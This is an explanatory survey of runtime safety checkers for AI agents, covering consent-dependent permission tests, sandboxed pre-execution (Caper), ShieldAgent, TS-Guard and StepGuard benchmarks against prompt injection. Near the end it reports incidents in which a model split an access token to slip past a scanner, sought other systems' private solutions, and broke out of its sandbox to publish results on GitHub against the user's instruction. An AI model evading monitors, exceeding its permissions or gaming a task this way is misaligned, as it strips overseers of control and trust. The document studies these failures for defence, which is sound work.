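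The classifier checked only 160 of the 253 actions and missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones among those 160. These figures imply that earlier rules had allowed about 51 of the 115 missed actions without sending them to the classifier, so even a perfect classifier would not have stopped them. Editing a file inside the project is usually harmless, but that file may control a shared system.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so their 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. An operator who gives vague instructions about shared systems can expect a figure closer to 81%.

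Human reviewers also often miss dangerous commands. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and were shown a clearly dangerous command in the text of a permission request. They refused it in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own files. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the comparison also leaves out the questions of consent that are hardest for auto mode.

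Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### When the same action needs different verdicts

Consent is part of the state, so a checker has to judge the same action differently when the consent changes. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 50 scenarios. Each scenario keeps the action fixed, such as a refund of a certain amount, and places it in two situations where it is permitted and two where it is forbidden. For instance, an employee may have permission to issue the refund in one situation, while in another a manager has withdrawn it. A checker that always accepts or always rejects the refund gets half the cases wrong.

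The final test had 160 cases across 40 scenarios. Two of the eight checkers judged every case correctly. Qwen3Guard classifies text by whether its content is harmful, so it can miss a forbidden action such as a refund, which contains no harmful language. It accepted all 80 permitted actions but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

A second test used 1,215 requests from real access-control software, whose rules supplied the correct answers. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. Adding a second checker that also had to approve each request prevented the wrong approval but blocked another 171 permitted requests.

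Jing and colleagues also found that a checker can seem cautious because its output is unreadable. They had a smaller model write a structured report on each action and blocked any action whose report they could not read. In one run, this stopped all 80 forbidden actions, but 58 of those blocks came from unreadable reports, and only 10 of the 80 permitted actions went through. Forcing the model to use the correct format raised the number of permitted actions that went through to 71, and the checker still stopped every forbidden action in that run.

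### Commands with hidden effects

The text of a command may not show what the command will do. Programmers often type "make clean" to remove temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. In one project the command may delete only files that the computer can rebuild, while in another it may delete the source code and its history. A checker that receives only the command has to give the same verdict in both projects.

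Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, solve this by running the command before judging it. Their system, Caper, saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, disconnects the workspace from the network and runs the command there. It then writes a short report that includes changed files, attempted connections and any passwords read. A language model compares this report with the user's task. If the model approves the command, the agent continues from the new state. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why the command was refused.

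In one recorded case, the agent ran a script that was supposed to check a project's software requirements. The model blocked it because the report showed that the script had read a file of secret credentials and tried to contact outside addresses, neither of which was apparent from the command.

The method resembles that of Giacobbe and Kroening, who ran an Atari emulator ahead of the game, but here a learned model still has to judge the result. Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two sets of tasks. On 682 tasks with various risks, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for the other systems. On 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a tool, the rates were 7.8% for Caper and at least 35.3% for the others. Each of these tasks also had a harmless version with the same command, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions.

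These comparisons used one run per task. They tested auto mode with a different model as its classifier, so they do not measure the version that Anthropic's customers use. Wu and colleagues also found that asking a model to predict a command's effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while observing the effects reduced both.

Caper can't undo anything that leaves the workspace. Disconnecting the network prevents a test run from sending an e-mail or a payment, but the report to the checker then shows only that the command tried to connect. Code that waits until next week to delete anything may also look harmless in the report.

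Anthropic has taken a more limited step in the same direction. The classifier in auto mode now receives a list of changed files before a command that could discard unsaved work. Before a code upload, it receives information about whether the destination is public or private. With this information and new rules about data, the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so the figure does not describe ordinary use.

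### Turning written policies into rules

An organisation often has a written policy but no program that enforces it. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to turn such policies into logical rules, for example "if the agent deletes a file, the user has consented". It groups the rules by action, so it checks a proposed purchase only against the rules about purchases.

For each relevant rule, models search the agent's history and observations for facts such as whether the user consented. A program then checks the rule against those facts. Extracted rules may be wrong or unimportant, so ShieldAgent learns a weight for each one from labelled or simulated examples. The program scores a situation by adding the weights of the rules that the situation satisfies and raising e to that sum. It then compares the score for taking the action with the score for not taking it.

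Suppose the rule about deletion has a weight of 2 and the user has not consented. Deleting the file breaks the rule and scores e⁰ = 1. Keeping it satisfies the rule and scores e² ≈ 7.39. As shares of the total, these are 0.12 and 0.88, so the difference is −0.76. With a threshold of 0, ShieldAgent rejects the deletion. If the user has consented, both options satisfy the rule, the difference is 0, and ShieldAgent accepts the deletion.

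The formula is explicit, but one of its inputs comes from a learned model. If that model misclassifies a vague remark as consent, the verdict will be wrong even though the formula is applied correctly.

Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on about 3,000 recorded runs of web agents, including runs in which attackers had manipulated the agent. The table averages the results for two types of attack.

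| Checker | Accuracy | False alarms | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 81.8% | 16.6% | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent, an earlier system | 83.1% | 12.5% | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 32.5 |

They also connected it to a working web agent to check each step and return feedback. On tasks in GitLab, a service for managing code, the agent followed the policy in 50.7% of the tasks it successfully completed, up from 22.8%, so it still broke a rule in almost half of them.

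### Training a model to judge each step

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, consider ShieldAgent too slow for checking every tool call. Their checker, TS-Guard, is a single language model with about 7 billion parameters. For each step, it judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed action is linked to an attack by a third party, and whether the action is safe. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 2,193 labelled steps from recorded agent runs. The reward for each step was 1, less 1/3 for each wrong judgement.

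The TS-Bench benchmark includes 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Checker | Unsafe steps caught (of 352) | False alarms (of 868) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 71.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 6 | 13 | 70.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77 | 33 | 74.8% |
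| GPT-4o | 352 | 540 | 55.7% |
| TS-Guard | 315 | 64 | 91.7% |

Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 moderate text, but most unsafe tool calls contain no offensive language. GPT-4o caught every unsafe step but also rejected most of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues observe that many checkers treat any sign of an attack in the history as a reason to reject the next action, even when the agent has ignored the attack.

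The system's response to a rejection mattered as much as the checker. Without protection, 56.2% of attacks on an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded, and the agent completed 26.9% of its users' tasks. Ending the run whenever TS-Guard detected a problem reduced successful attacks to 0.95%, but also reduced completed tasks to 20.8%. When the agent instead received TS-Guard's analysis and continued, 1.16% of attacks succeeded and completed tasks rose to 42.8%, because the agent could drop the attacker's instruction and return to the user's task.

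The explanation is important. In another test with a different agent, attackers succeeded in 7.0% of cases when the agent received the full analysis and in 26.0% when it received only the safety rating.

StepGuard is a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues report that it averaged 84.8% accuracy on two sets of single steps from TS-Bench, compared with 84.0% for TS-Guard and 81.3% for GPT-5.4. It did better on hidden attacks (95.7%) than on harmful requests (73.8%). Llama Guard 3 scored 82.2% on the harmful requests, probably because the harm is easier to recognise from the text. In two tests with working agents, StepGuard reduced the rate of successful attacks by 77.3% on average, while the share of completed tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points.

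All of these checkers act only when the agent is in use. TS-Guard and StepGuard were trained with reinforcement learning, but the agents they protect were not. Mou and colleagues leave training the agent and checker together for future work, and warn that training them separately may cause mismatches between the agent's reasoning and the checker's verdicts.

### Harm from a sequence of acceptable actions

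Suppose a company lets its agent issue refunds of up to $100 without approval, and the agent issues 200 refunds of $90 to the same customer. Each refund passes the check, but together they cost $18,000. If the state includes the total refunded so far, a simple rule can stop this.

Many harmful sequences of actions have no running total to track. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. A scanner blocked one attempt because it contained an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces, neither of which looked like a token to the scanner, and rejoined them while its program was running.

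A step-by-step checker could in principle catch this if it received the whole history and could identify the purpose of each piece. Auto mode's classifier does receive the earlier tool calls, and its instructions include examining the contents of programs that the agent writes and then runs. But a session can last for days, and its purpose may become clear only from many actions together. The reachability methods for robots estimate such delayed harm by predicting what will happen next, which is much harder for an agent with internet access.

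OpenAI paused its internal use of the model and added a monitor that reviews the agent's whole sequence of actions as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is getting around a limit set by the user or the system. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. A false alarm therefore interrupts the session, and OpenAI says the first version was deliberately cautious.

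To test the monitor and its other new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran, so the low severity rating partly reflects luck. The comparison is also less exact because the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the recreated situations. OpenAI published neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate.

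A monitor that checks a sequence of actions must also raise the alarm before the harm is complete. In another incident, the user told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then published the results on GitHub, a public site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other researchers had already read it and used the method in their own work.
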